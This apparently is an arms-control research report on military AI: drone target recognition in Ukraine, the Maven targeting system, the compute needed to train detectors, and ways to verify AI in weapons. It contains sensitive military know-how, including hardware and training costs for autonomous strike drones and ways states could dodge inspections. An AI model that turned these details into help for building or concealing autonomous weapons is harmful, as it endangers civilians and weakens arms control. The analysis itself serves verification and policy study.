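| ZIR (Ukraine) | Unnamed | Finds targets and guides the drone to them | Company's account to CSIS |
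| Molniya test version (Russia) | Jetson Orin | Selects an object at a place people chose | Ukrainian study of wreckage and code |
| V2U (Russia) | Jetson Orin in a Leetop A203 | Probably selects targets | Ukrainian study of intercepted drones |
| Shahed with camera (Russia) | Jetson Orin | Probably terminal guidance | Ukrainian study of a recovered drone |
| Swedish strike drone | Jetson Orin Nano | Selects targets | Press report by Downing |

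Russia built its systems on this list despite being weak in the kind of computing that inspectors would count. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) contrasts the Molniya with Russia's poor position in the wider AI race. According to Bondar's summary, Russia's national strategy aims to raise the country's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. At 16-bit precision, that would be a rise from about 74 H100-equivalents to about 1,000. The strategy may instead mean the 64-bit precision usual for scientific supercomputers, which would put the starting figure at roughly 1,100 H100s. On either reading, Russia's capacity is tiny next to a world stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

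### Sensors, air defense and ground vehicles

Some of the most useful onboard AI in the war runs on devices that carry no weapon. Zvook is a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles flying too low for radar. Each station has a curved dish that concentrates the sound and a shoebox-sized computer that analyzes it. The software separates aircraft from cars, birds and voices, then classifies the source as a helicopter, a cruise missile or a drone with a gasoline engine.

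According to CSIS, an acoustic station costs about $500 and can detect drones up to 4.8 kilometers away and cruise missiles up to 6.9 kilometers away. A detection usually reaches the army's shared digital map within 12 seconds, and 1.6 percent of detections are false alarms. The network covers about 20,000 square kilometers, some 3 percent of Ukraine. If each station covers a circle with a radius of 4.8 kilometers, the network needs at least 280 stations, or about $140,000 worth of equipment. The real number must be higher, because the newest stations locate a target by comparing the direction of its sound from several places.

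The $500 Zvook device has also changed how Ukraine uses its radars. An active radar reveals its position to attackers, so crews now leave many radars off until the microphones detect something. However, the performance figures appear to come from people involved with the system, and the false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many drones the microphones miss.

AI has also begun to guide the drones that shoot down other drones. Ukraine started using piloted interceptors in August 2025. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026), a June 2026 repost of a New York Times report by Maria Varenikova, describes newer interceptors that AI steers, which had destroyed dozens of Russian drones. That is a small number, since Russia has launched hundreds in a single night, but interception suits onboard guidance well because the target is fast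 and stands out against the sky, and a pilot has little time to correct a mistake. A wrongly identified object in the air is also less likely to be a civilian than one at a gas station.

AI has changed ground combat much less. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of robot vehicles and drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, but people steered all of them by remote control. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to work on autonomous navigation for ground vehicles, which must cope with mud, ditches and rubble. A year later the Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* (2025) described ground robots taking over dangerous engineering work, and supply robots that crews had converted for attack. These new jobs do not depend on AI. Gun turrets that recognize targets are a partial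 exception. Crews can mount them on trucks or robot vehicles, but a person does the driving.

### Why most drones still have a pilot

Fiber-optic drones avoid jamming without AI. Each one unwinds a hair-thin glass cable as it flies. Video and commands travel through the cable, so jammers do not affect them, and the pilot has a clear picture until impact. Both armies use these drones in large numbers. The cable limits range, adds weight that could have been explosives, can snag or break, and ties one pilot to one drone. But because a person is looking at the target, this method avoids recognition errors by software.

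This makes the value of terminal guidance harder to judge. The success rates CSIS collected compare guided drones with radio-controlled ones, which are the weakest alternative when jammed. The advantage over a fiber-optic drone might be small at short range. It would be larger beyond the cable's reach, or when one person launches several drones at once.

Some ways to counter jamming are even simpler. The VGI-9 has a "cruise control" mode that needs no AI and holds a drone's altitude, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Radios that hop between frequencies help larger drones. According to the Snake Island Institute, Russia has put Starlink satellite terminals on some Molniya-2 drones, close relatives of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, so pilots can also fly them from far away.

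Even in long-range strikes, Ukraine's most successful use of onboard AI, people often control the last step of the attack. The drones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints and cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometers wide along the border. An onboard computer works out each drone's position from stored satellite images. But the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, relies mainly on manual control for its final approach. One operator told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission.

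Recognition is less reliable in battle than in tests. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade ordinary and infrared camera images, and the software makes more mistakes on city streets. Both armies also put out inflatable tanks and false guns. CSIS reports that AI can identify some decoys that people mistake for real weapons, but also that decoys are among the most pressing problems for AI. Both can be true because a model may recognize last month's decoys and fail on a new design until its developers retrain it. Recognition ranges have improved from about 300 meters to an average of 1 kilometer in combat, and to 2 kilometers in good conditions. The difference between the last two figures gives some idea of how much smoke, weather and camouflage reduce the range.

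Errors also matter more when nobody confirms the target. If terminal guidance loses a tank behind a tree, the army loses a cheap drone, whereas a drone choosing its own targets kills the passengers if it mistakes a bus for a military truck. ZIR's list of recognizable objects includes civilian cars and minivans, which soldiers on both sides also drive, and the shape of a van doesn't show who is inside.

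The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argued in June 2025 that AI's effect on the fighting was still limited, although Russia and Ukraine had been working on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023. Part of that assessment is now out of date, because Russia has since tested the Molniya in groups over a city and Ukraine has begun intercepting drones with AI. But the Times found in August 2026 that both armies were still using machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets an operator had already chosen.

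## What does military AI still need from data centers?

A drone's vision model needs little from a data center. A single gaming graphics card can train one in a day or two, and can update it in minutes when the enemy changes its camouflage. Data centers matter far more for software that analyzes intelligence, nominates targets and plans strikes. The best-documented system of this kind, the US military's Maven Smart System, had more than 100,000 users by September 2026.

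### Collecting and labeling the data

Ukraine's developers spend much of their effort preparing data. The army's Delta intelligence system receives tens of terabytes of video, photos, sound and text a day, according to CSIS. Before this footage can train a detector, people have to draw boxes around the vehicles and name them. A Defense Ministry team called Avengers recruited volunteers and private companies to help, and wrote common rules so that everyone's labels would match. The team also keeps a separate set of test images, which show the same tank in different colors, hidden in a bush or covered with an antidrone net.

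A vetted drone maker can ask for footage that matches its own camera, resolution and flight altitude. Avengers found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one comprehensive model. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the data stays on government computers. Companies train their models there and take away only the finished guidance software, encrypted so that Russia cannot easily copy it from a captured drone.

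Other developers manage without state data. ZIR's maker trained its target-recognition software on open-source material. Real footage is often too sensitive to move between sites or too large to transmit, but a developer can also generate artificial images of a vehicle from any angle and in any weather. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes a partnership using such images between Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes software for edge AI, and AI Verse, a French producer of synthetic images.

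Simulation plays a similar role for software that flies aircraft. Training a control network with a million parameters on 10 billion simulated steps would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations. The simulator might use much more computing, but a limit on training operations would probably not count it, because it does the same kind of work as a video game.

### How much computing the training takes

A small object detector needs up to about 30 billion operations to process an image. Learning from the image takes roughly three times as many, because the software must also work out how to correct each weight. Developers of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, train them on COCO, a public collection with about 118,000 labeled training images, and may go through the whole set 500 times:

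- 118,000 images × 500 passes × 90 billion operations ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ operations

A gaming card that sustained 50 trillion operations a second would finish in about 30 hours. Even an Orin Nano, at a tenth of that speed, could finish in under two weeks.

Training the detector takes about 1,900 times fewer operations than 10²², the reporting level in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. To reach that level, an army would have to train the detector on about a billion labeled images, using each one 100 times.

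A small vision-language model takes far more. Training such a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Alibaba built the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on a language model trained on about 18 trillion tokens, and then added about 4 trillion tokens of text and images:

- 6 × 3 billion parameters × 22 trillion tokens ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations

That is 40 times the reporting level. The 7-billion-parameter version comes to roughly 10²⁴, about where the treaty's ban on training would begin. Only the smallest models stay below 10²², such as Hugging Face's 500-million-parameter SmolVLM, whose language component took about 9 × 10²¹.

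But an army has little reason to repeat such a run, because Alibaba and Hugging Face have already released these models for anyone to download. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter model on a million military images, at 500 tokens each and with three passes, would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 could do that in about a day, using less than a three-thousandth of the computation the draft treaty allows for further training of existing models.

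| Job | Operations | Compared with the 10²² reporting level |
|---|---|---|
| Update a detector with 10,000 new images | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 200,000 times smaller |
| Train a small detector on COCO | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 1,900 times smaller |
| Fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 370 times smaller |
| Train a detector on 10 million larger images | 4 × 10²⁰ | 28 times smaller |
| Train a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model from scratch | 4 × 10²³ | 40 times larger |

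The fourth row assumes 100 passes and images with four times as many pixels, and is meant as a generous upper estimate for a military detector.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for still larger runs, probably of around 10²⁵ operations. All the jobs in the table are far smaller.

Training the detector in a monitored data center would occupy one H100 for an evening. In a facility with 10,000 chips, no power reading would reveal it, but inspectors could still find it by checking the work of every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of eight proposed agreements, that monitoring within a declared facility still works as the threshold falls, because it applies to each chip individually. But a state that wanted to hide a detector would not need the facility, because it could train one on a single gaming card, and the study leaves gaming cards out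 of its analysis.

### Distillation into small models

Distillation can replace some of the human labeling. In its simplest form, a large model labels each image, and the small model learns from those labels. The small model can also learn to match the probabilities the large model assigns. If the large model gives an image a 70 percent chance of being a truck and a 25 percent chance of being an armored carrier, the small model learns that the two look alike, information that a single label would leave out.

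Labeling images with the large model may take more computing than training the small detector. If the large model had 100 billion active parameters and processed 1,500 tokens per image, labeling a million images would take 3 × 10²⁰ operations, about 60 times as many as training the detector. A server with eight H100s could finish in roughly a day. Labeling is inference, so a limit on training would not apply to it.

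An army that uses distillation therefore needs a large model, but it doesn't necessarily have to train one. A downloaded model could be good enough for ordinary vehicles. It would be less reliable on equipment that seldom appears in public photographs, and the small model would reproduce its mistakes. The Avengers team had a similar problem in 2022, when no commercial product could classify Russian equipment in drone footage, and it had to build its own models to help the people doing the labeling.

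### Retraining as the enemy adapts

According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their vision models to keep up with new decoys and camouflage. CSIS gives an interval only for the Zvook microphone network. When a new type of weapon appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings. It then retrains the model and updates all the stations remotely.

Most of the week is spent waiting for recordings. A drone maker could train on 10,000 new images, passing through them 50 times, in about 15 minutes on a gaming card or about two and a half hours on an Orin Nano. Cutting an army off from its data centers would therefore do little to slow retraining, as long as the army still had footage and people to label it.

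Getting the footage back can be difficult. Bosch, writing about commercial products, points out that a company sees every failure when its model runs in its own data center, but by default sees none when the model runs on millions of devices. The problem is worse for an attack drone, which destroys its own recordings when it explodes and may have had no radio link before that.

Some companies want to retrain models on the devices themselves. In federated learning, each device adjusts its copy of the model using its own images and sends only the changes to a server, which combines them and returns an improved model. For a detector with 10 million parameters, the changes take up about 20 megabytes, while an hour of high-definition video can exceed 2 gigabytes. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026) offers vision models that improve through this kind of local fine-tuning, and lists Jetson modules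 and Raspberry Pi computers among its supported hardware.

This is sales material, and the method does not solve the labeling problem, since someone still has to tell the device which of its guesses were wrong. It also suits fixed cameras and reconnaissance drones better than weapons that fly once. But the arithmetic is sound, and if federated learning became common, some military training would happen in places that no proposal for inspecting data centers would cover.

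### Maven Smart System

The second kind of dependence lasts as long as the software is in use. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have AI review drone video. It now includes Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by the software company Palantir and described in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The system puts many sources of intelligence on one map. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed it 179 sources.

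The military can run a strike in Maven from start to finish. Vision models search satellite and drone images and draw a box around each possible target, and an analyst reviews each one. The software then ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user picks one, orders the attack and watches the result. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems.

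The number of Maven Smart System users has grown quickly. CSIS puts it at more than 20,000 in May 2025. In September 2026, a senior Pentagon official said that about 50,000 people had used the system in January and that the war with Iran had since pushed the number above 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every US combatant command was already using it.

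Officials credit the system with large effects:

- In the first 24 hours of the war, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before.
- They struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.
- In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

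These figures measure speed and staffing, not how many targets were correctly identified or how much the strikes achieved. Air forces also prepare target lists before a war, so the first day's total partly reflects months of earlier work. The number of strikes also depends on the supply of aircraft and munitions. The comparison of staff sizes is more informative, but one figure comes from an exercise and the other from a real invasion.

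CSIS cites one anonymous official's estimate that computer vision made targeting ten times as fast and that large language models added a further factor of five. This is weak evidence, but if the estimate is right, even the main American example of data-center AI owes much of its speed to computer vision. The Pentagon could probably train many of its vision models below the draft treaty's reporting level, so inspectors might never see that training.

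Military AI is less advanced in logistics than in tactical uses. At the conference Harper covered, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley said the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains for a war lasting 90 or 180 days. The Army has begun to buy software for this, and *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (Terrill, 2026) reports one such contract. Cyber operations also use large models in data centers, but raise separate verification problems.

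### Frontier models on classified networks

In Maven, language models let an analyst ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and compare possible courses of action. They also help officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies. At the time of CSIS's account, all of this ran on Claude, a model from Anthropic, which was the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks.

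A military that relies on models in data centers depends on its supplier as well as its chips. In 2026 Anthropic refused to accept contract language allowing "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, which required military vendors to remove Claude from products they used in their Pentagon work. A federal judge later blocked the label permanently, according to *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026). SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but a Pentagon official said fitting a new model into those systems takes a lot of work. Once a detector is installed on a drone, nobody can withdraw it in this way.

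There is less evidence on China. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military tenders mentioned DeepSeek's models, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used them. A tender records what an army hopes to buy, and China appears to have published nothing comparable to Maven's user numbers. Still, DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the Chinese military can run them on closed networks without the company's help. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the level at which their proposed treaty would ban training. But the ban would apply only to new training, and the treaty is meant to preserve access to existing AI.

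The Pentagon has not said how many chips Maven's language models need, but a rough estimate is possible. If each of 100,000 users had a model read and write 100,000 tokens a day, with 100 billion parameters active for each token, the total would be 2 × 10²¹ operations a day. About 60 H100s could supply that at a fifth of their peak speed. Several hundred would probably cover the busiest hours and give each region its own copy of the models. If each user instead had an AI agent that processed 10 million tokens a day, the estimate of 60 H100s would rise to about 6,000.

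Any of these totals would exceed the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, so the chips would have to be in monitored facilities. If a state hid them, satellites might miss them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect reliable detection only above about 10,000 H100s. Even in a declared facility, inspectors checking whether chips were training or running models would learn little about what the work was for, and a military would resist showing them more. Harack and colleagues assume that a future treaty may need to govern such secret uses, so they look for checks that reveal only whether a state followed the rules.

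James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that the US Department of Defense cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centers and that secure computing is one of its biggest challenges. He has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program to build data centers that the government would own and contractors would operate. Inspectors could locate these more easily than a gaming graphics card in a drone workshop, but governments would be more reluctant to let them in.

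### Servers in trucks, ships and command posts

AI Arsenal would also put computers in containers near the front. The Army already has a vehicle-mounted system called TITAN, which collects data from drones, aircraft, satellites and ground sensors and uses onboard AI to recommend targets for long-range weapons. An analyst approves or rejects each recommendation. According to DefenseScoop's *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026), the Army has received ten prototypes and ordered eight more stations. Four of the new stations will go on medium trucks and four on lighter vehicles.

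The Army has not said which chips TITAN uses, but a truck could carry data-center accelerators. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory and draws about 10 kilowatts, which a towed generator can supply. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 336 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it would fit. The new stations cost $24 million each on average, and eight H100s would add about 1 percent to that. A truck a few kilometers behind the front could therefore run a model too large for any small drone.

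Three such trucks parked together would count as a data center under the draft treaty, and so would a large drone depot. A single warship could also count, because a destroyer generates several megawatts and could spare 100 kilowatts for about 80 H100s.

Satellites would not find these servers, because a warship's engines give off far more heat than its computers. Chip tracking is more promising. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that following each accelerator from the factory to its destination remains effective however small the group of chips is. Tracking could show that a navy had bought 80 H100s, even if inspectors never boarded the ship. It would work less well for accelerators already in circulation. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 percent of the total in specific buildings. A navy could also use gaming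 cards, which this analysis does not cover.

Some command systems may need only a few chips. If Delta's daily intake were 30 terabytes of high-definition video, that would equal about 550 cameras recording around the clock. A small detection model could search all of it with about three H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed, or about 50 if it searched every frame at 4K resolution. CSIS reports that Ukraine finds such analysis expensive and reserves some of it for blurry or high-altitude footage that people struggle to read.

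### Do command systems or autonomous drones matter more?

People who emphasize large models argue that a weapon is useful only if someone knows where to send it. Intelligence services collect far more than their staff can examine. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Maven's founding director has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Software that removes this bottleneck improves every weapon a military already has, including those with no AI. Large models are also improving quickly, and a military can switch to a better one in its data centers without replacing any weapons.

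The case for autonomy at the front begins with jamming and the shortage of soldiers. Jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot 200 meters from a tank, and even a perfect map does not help then. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that they want to replace soldiers in direct combat with unmanned systems, and they are pursuing this with small models on cheap chips. According to Breaking Defense, Bondar said the approach works only because Ukraine limited its ambitions and built many small, specialized systems instead of a few huge ones. Russia built its autonomous drones with very little data-center computing.

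The two sides are partly describing different wars. The United States fought Iran with plenty of sensors and long-range weapons, but analysts' time was scarce. Ukraine and Russia have millions of cheap drones but lack a reliable way to guide them over the last few hundred meters. The draft treaty would begin with the United States and China, whose militaries have large satellite networks and many long-range missiles. Command systems probably matter more to them at present than drone guidance does, which makes a data-center agreement more relevant than the evidence from Ukraine alone would suggest. That could change if either country built drones on Ukraine's scale.

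Losing a data center would immediately cut Maven's users off from its language models, but a drone would keep recognizing tanks until the enemy changed how its tanks looked. By then, the drone's makers could have retrained the model elsewhere.

### Where each model runs and what inspectors would see

The table applies the draft treaty's thresholds for training runs and groups of chips. Two of the examples come from flight tests. Scaleout says its test drone in Sweden, apparently the one Downing described, ran YOLO detectors on a Jetson Orin Nano at −18 °C to find missile launchers and command vehicles. In the other test, software from the American company Shield AI flew a jet-powered drone using only onboard computing, according to Defense Advancement's *Tactical Drone Autonomously Flown with AI & Open Software*.

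| Mission | Where the model runs | Hardware | Would inspectors see the training? | Would they see the use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Small attack drone | Low-cost computer drawing a few watts | No | No |
| Autonomous target selection | Attack drone | Jetson Orin Nano or similar | No | No |
| Flying a jet drone | Aircraft | Rugged computer with a graphics processor | Probably not | No |
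| Listening for drones and missiles | Microphone station | Shoebox-sized computer | No | No |
| Describing a scene in words | Larger drone or vehicle | Orin Nano to Jetson Thor | Only if the state trained the model from scratch | No |
| Searching drone video | Government servers | Roughly 3 to 50 H100s | No | Only above 16 H100s |
| Nominating targets near the front | Truck, ship or command post | Unnamed; could be data-center chips | Only for a new large model | Only above 16 H100s in one place, and mainly through chip tracking |
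| Intelligence analysis and strike planning | Data center | Hundreds to thousands of H100s | Yes for a new large language model; probably not for vision models | They would see the chips, but not the purpose |
| Logistics | Data center | Shared with other work | Only for a new large model | They would see the chips, but not the purpose |

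## Can the AI inside a weapon be verified?

Nobody can yet prove before a battle that an armed drone will leave the choice of target to a person. The same camera, chip and model can help a pilot or replace one, and the owner can change the software in seconds. Evidence examined after an attack is more promising. It can come from sealed records that the attacking state keeps or from wreckage that its enemy recovers, though a state that cheats carefully could defeat both checks.

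Researchers have studied how to verify the AI inside weapons for over a decade, and Harack and colleagues call it the most explored part of AI verification. They still expect five years of serious effort to achieve much less for weapons than for data centers. For now, states mostly police themselves, each by its own reading of the rules, and outsiders see very little of how they do it.

### Why weapons are harder to check than data centers

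Harack and colleagues divide the making of an AI-enabled weapon into three stages: developers build and test a model, someone installs it in a device ("pairing"), and the armed forces activate it in use. Inspectors could in principle check a weapon at any stage, but training a small object detector leaves little for them to find, since one gaming card can do it in a day or two. Pairing is even quicker. A detector with 10 million parameters takes up about 10 megabytes, which an Orin Nano's network connection can carry in a tenth of a second.

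Because of this speed, a state can make a weapon non-compliant after inspectors have approved it, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had already warned that making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous might take only the flip of a software switch. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted that a state could alter a drone's code as soon as the inspection ended. Harack and colleagues also cite Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) on the problem.

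An agreement could not simply forbid updates. Armies need to retrain their vision models frequently, as Ukraine does, or the models will soon stop recognizing their targets. New software on a drone would therefore give inspectors no reason to suspect cheating, but they would have to examine every new version.

The other obstacle is the tradeoff between transparency and security. A state has to reveal something about its weapons to prove that it is complying, and Harack and colleagues warn that an adversary could use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures. Suppose inspectors obtained a copy of a drone's object detector and passed it to their own army. The army's engineers could try thousands of camouflage patterns on pictures of their own tanks until they found one that the detector missed. A gaming graphics card that sustained 50 trillion operations a second could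 run a lightweight detector on 5,000 images a second.

Special hardware and a neutral facility that both sides monitor might ease this tradeoff for data centers, because the chips stay in one place. A weapon has to go to the battlefield, and the states most interested in inspecting it are often the ones it would be used against.

### Keeping the AI away from the trigger

Inspectors could check only what the model can control, instead of examining the model itself. The prover would show them the weapon's circuits and documents, and they would confirm that no path leads from the AI to, for example, the missile release. They would have to repeat some version of this check on every weapon of the same type.

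Mittelsteadt worked out how inspectors could check, without examining the whole drone, whether AI can fire its weapons. Engineers would divide the drone into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which they may not. Inspectors would assume that every quarantine zone contains AI. They would then trace the commands that reach the weapon-release system back to their source. If a command to fire could come from a quarantine zone, the drone would fail the inspection. It would pass if such commands could come only from a human operator, along a path the inspectors can see.

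All commands would go through a checkpoint, a piece of software short enough for an inspector to read and understand. The checkpoint might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but reject a firing order from the same AI. A stricter solution would be to have no wire between the AI and the release system.

This suits a large drone that fires missiles and returns to base. Small attack drones have no comparable trigger because they strike by flying into the target, so whatever steers the drone in its last seconds also controls the attack. An agreement could require a human signal to arm the explosive, but a jammer near the target might block the signal. If the operator armed the drone before it came within the jammer's range, the software could still choose what to hit.

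Harack and colleagues point out that a state could also have a computer at a remote station send the order to fire, so inspectors would find nothing wrong with the drone itself. They add that the restriction would still have some value, because having to stay in contact with the station would limit the weapon's range.

An enemy would learn from the inspection how human commands reach the weapon, and so which signals to jam or forge. Mittelsteadt accepts that openness increases the risk of cyberattack, and expects engineers to keep their most secret technology out of the inspected zones. Most existing weapons would need a redesign first, because their parts are too interconnected to separate the inspected zones from the rest. Harack and colleagues suggest adapting methods from nuclear arms control, including a proposed way to compare a warhead with a reference object while keeping the warhead's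 design secret, but nobody has yet adapted such methods to drones.

### Making the onboard computer too weak

A state might instead prove that its weapon lacks the computing power, memory, internal bandwidth or electricity for full autonomy. Hardware is harder to change than software, so this would partly solve the update problem. But a small detector needs very little of any of these resources. The table uses the lighter of the detectors discussed earlier, which needs about 10 billion operations per image.

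| Resource | What the detector needs | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.01 TOPS at 1 image a second; 0.3 TOPS at 30 | Orin Nano: 33 TOPS (dense peak) |
| Memory for the weights | 10 MB at 8 bits | One uncompressed high-definition image: 6 MB |
| Bandwidth for the weights | 0.3 GB/s at 30 images a second | Orin Nano: 102 GB/s |
| Power | A few watts | A camera drone in flight: about 160 W |

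One image a second is enough to find a parked truck or a fuel tank. If a chip sustained only a tenth of its peak speed, it would need a peak of 0.1 TOPS for this. A cap meant to prevent it would have to be lower still:

- 0.1 TOPS × 8 bits = a TPP of 0.8

Ordinary phones would exceed a performance cap of 0.8, and so would the Raspberry Pi computers that run much of Ukraine's guidance software. The lowest threshold in the US export rule for AI chips is 2,000 times as high, at 1,600. A limit on memory would be no easier to set, because a computer with too little memory to store the detector could hardly store two frames of high-definition video. Limiting the power supply would not work either, since the motors need far more electricity than the chip.

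A cap this low would also ban terminal guidance, which an agreement might want to allow. No computing limit can separate terminal guidance from autonomous target selection, because the difference is whether the software waits for a person's decision after it detects a possible target, such as a truck.

Inspectors who looked for AI chips instead of measuring speed would run into the same problem. Mittelsteadt proposed looking for chips as a quick initial check, citing a McKinsey forecast that specialized chips would soon dominate AI systems, but conceded that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a weapon is not autonomous. Mittelsteadt's caution is more accurate for small drones, because an ordinary processor that sustained 50 billion operations a second could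 run the light detector five times a second, or about 20 times a second on images half as wide and half as high.

A cap could do more to keep larger models out of weapons. A drone limited to 1 GB of memory could not hold a model of more than about 2 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and that would exclude most models able to interpret a complicated order. But the smallest vision-language models would still fit, and models of a given size keep getting better, so states would have to lower the cap repeatedly.

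This might be the least revealing of the possible checks. But an enemy who knew the chip and its memory could still estimate how quickly the weapon reacts and how much detail it sees, and could try to cut off the supply of parts. Ukraine already learns much of this from wreckage and publishes lists of the components it finds. States would have more to lose by letting inspectors open weapons they have not yet used.

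Diplomats have shown little interest in such a cap. Harack and colleagues call it a distant hypothetical, because the international debate has moved from weapons' technical capabilities to whether they remain under a responsible chain of human command.

### Checking which model is installed

If an agreement allowed some models and banned others, a state would have to prove that its model is allowed and that the weapon runs that model. For a drone, inspectors would have to approve the whole program, not just the model, because a detection model only detects objects, and other software determines whether the drone attacks or asks a pilot.

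Once inspectors have approved a program, they could use a cryptographic hash to recognize it later. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backward from the string to the file. Mittelsteadt proposed that inspectors record the hash of an approved program and compare it with a new hash at their next visit. A device on the drone could also compute and broadcast the hash from time to time.

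The weakness is in how the drone produces its hash. If the drone's own computer reports it, a dishonest program can simply repeat the approved string. Inspectors would need hardware that reads the installed software correctly and that the owner cannot alter. Harack and colleagues consider three versions, none of which exists in a form that states could rely on:

- **A fingerprint of the encrypted model.** Both sides watch as the prover loads the approved model in a secure facility. The weapon encrypts the model with a secret key of its own, and inspectors record a fingerprint of the result. They can check the fingerprint later without ever seeing the model.
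- **A licensed chip.** The chip runs only with a license for an approved model. Reliable licensing of this kind is not yet available.
- **A permanent match.** The model will run only on that weapon, and the weapon will run only that model. This would solve the software update problem by making updates impossible, which few armies would accept.

The fingerprint is the least speculative of the three, and Harack and colleagues think that several years of focused work might produce it. Using it during a war would be harder. If an army updated 10,000 drones a week and each took five minutes to load and check, the work would take 833 hours a week, enough to occupy about 21 full-time inspectors. The greater difficulty would be bringing 10,000 drones back from the front every week to a building that the enemy also monitors.

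Mittelsteadt's most unusual idea is to monitor a drone's software through its radio emissions, without reading the code. Computers give off faint radio waves, known as Van Eck radiation, in a pattern that depends on the code they are running. A sensor on the drone would record the normal pattern and alert inspectors if it changed. In research funded by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, this method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. However, measurements on a drone would be much noisier. Mittelsteadt lists chip wear, power lines and jamming equipment as possible sources of error, and a routine software update could also change the pattern.

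An enemy who saw only the hash could learn when the software changed, but almost nothing else. The model is at greater risk during loading and whenever it is on the weapon in readable form, because anyone who captures the drone could copy it. The proposed encryption would help inspectors and also protect the model from being copied.

### Sealing a record of each attack

The remaining approach concerns how an army uses its weapons rather than what they could do. A chip in the weapon might enforce the rules, much as civilian satellite-navigation receivers shut down at speeds or altitudes that suggest a missile. But the checks would take computing power from the weapon's other tasks, and the owner could study the chip and find a way around them. Armies are also unlikely to accept a weapon that might switch itself off in combat.

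Gubrud and Altmann proposed to keep records instead. They thought that proving the absence of an autonomous mode in software was virtually impossible, and that armies would find the attempt far too intrusive. Their scheme would check after an attack whether a person had ordered it:

1. The operator and the commander identify themselves with codes, possibly stored on physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
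2. The control station records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands to select and attack the target.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores a hash of this record together with the time. The hash and the time form a "use of force identifier".
4. The station sends the identifier to a second glass box on the weapon, which has also noted when the weapon fired.
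5. Inspectors from a treaty organization visit periodically to collect the identifiers. The state keeps the records themselves.
6. If someone alleges an illegal attack, the organization asks for the record and computes its hash again. If the state has altered the record, the two hashes will not match.

The order must have been given before the weapon fired, because a later order cannot have caused the attack. An identifier on the weapon also proves that it was in contact with the station.

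The scheme needs no new science. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes for a million attacks would take up 32 megabytes. If each full record contained two minutes of high-definition video from three cameras, a million records would take up about 200 terabytes, roughly what Ukraine's Delta system may receive in a week. Harack and colleagues worry that onboard storage could be impractical for weapons that operate alone for months. That concern is reasonable for an underwater drone, but not for a drone that flies for half an hour.

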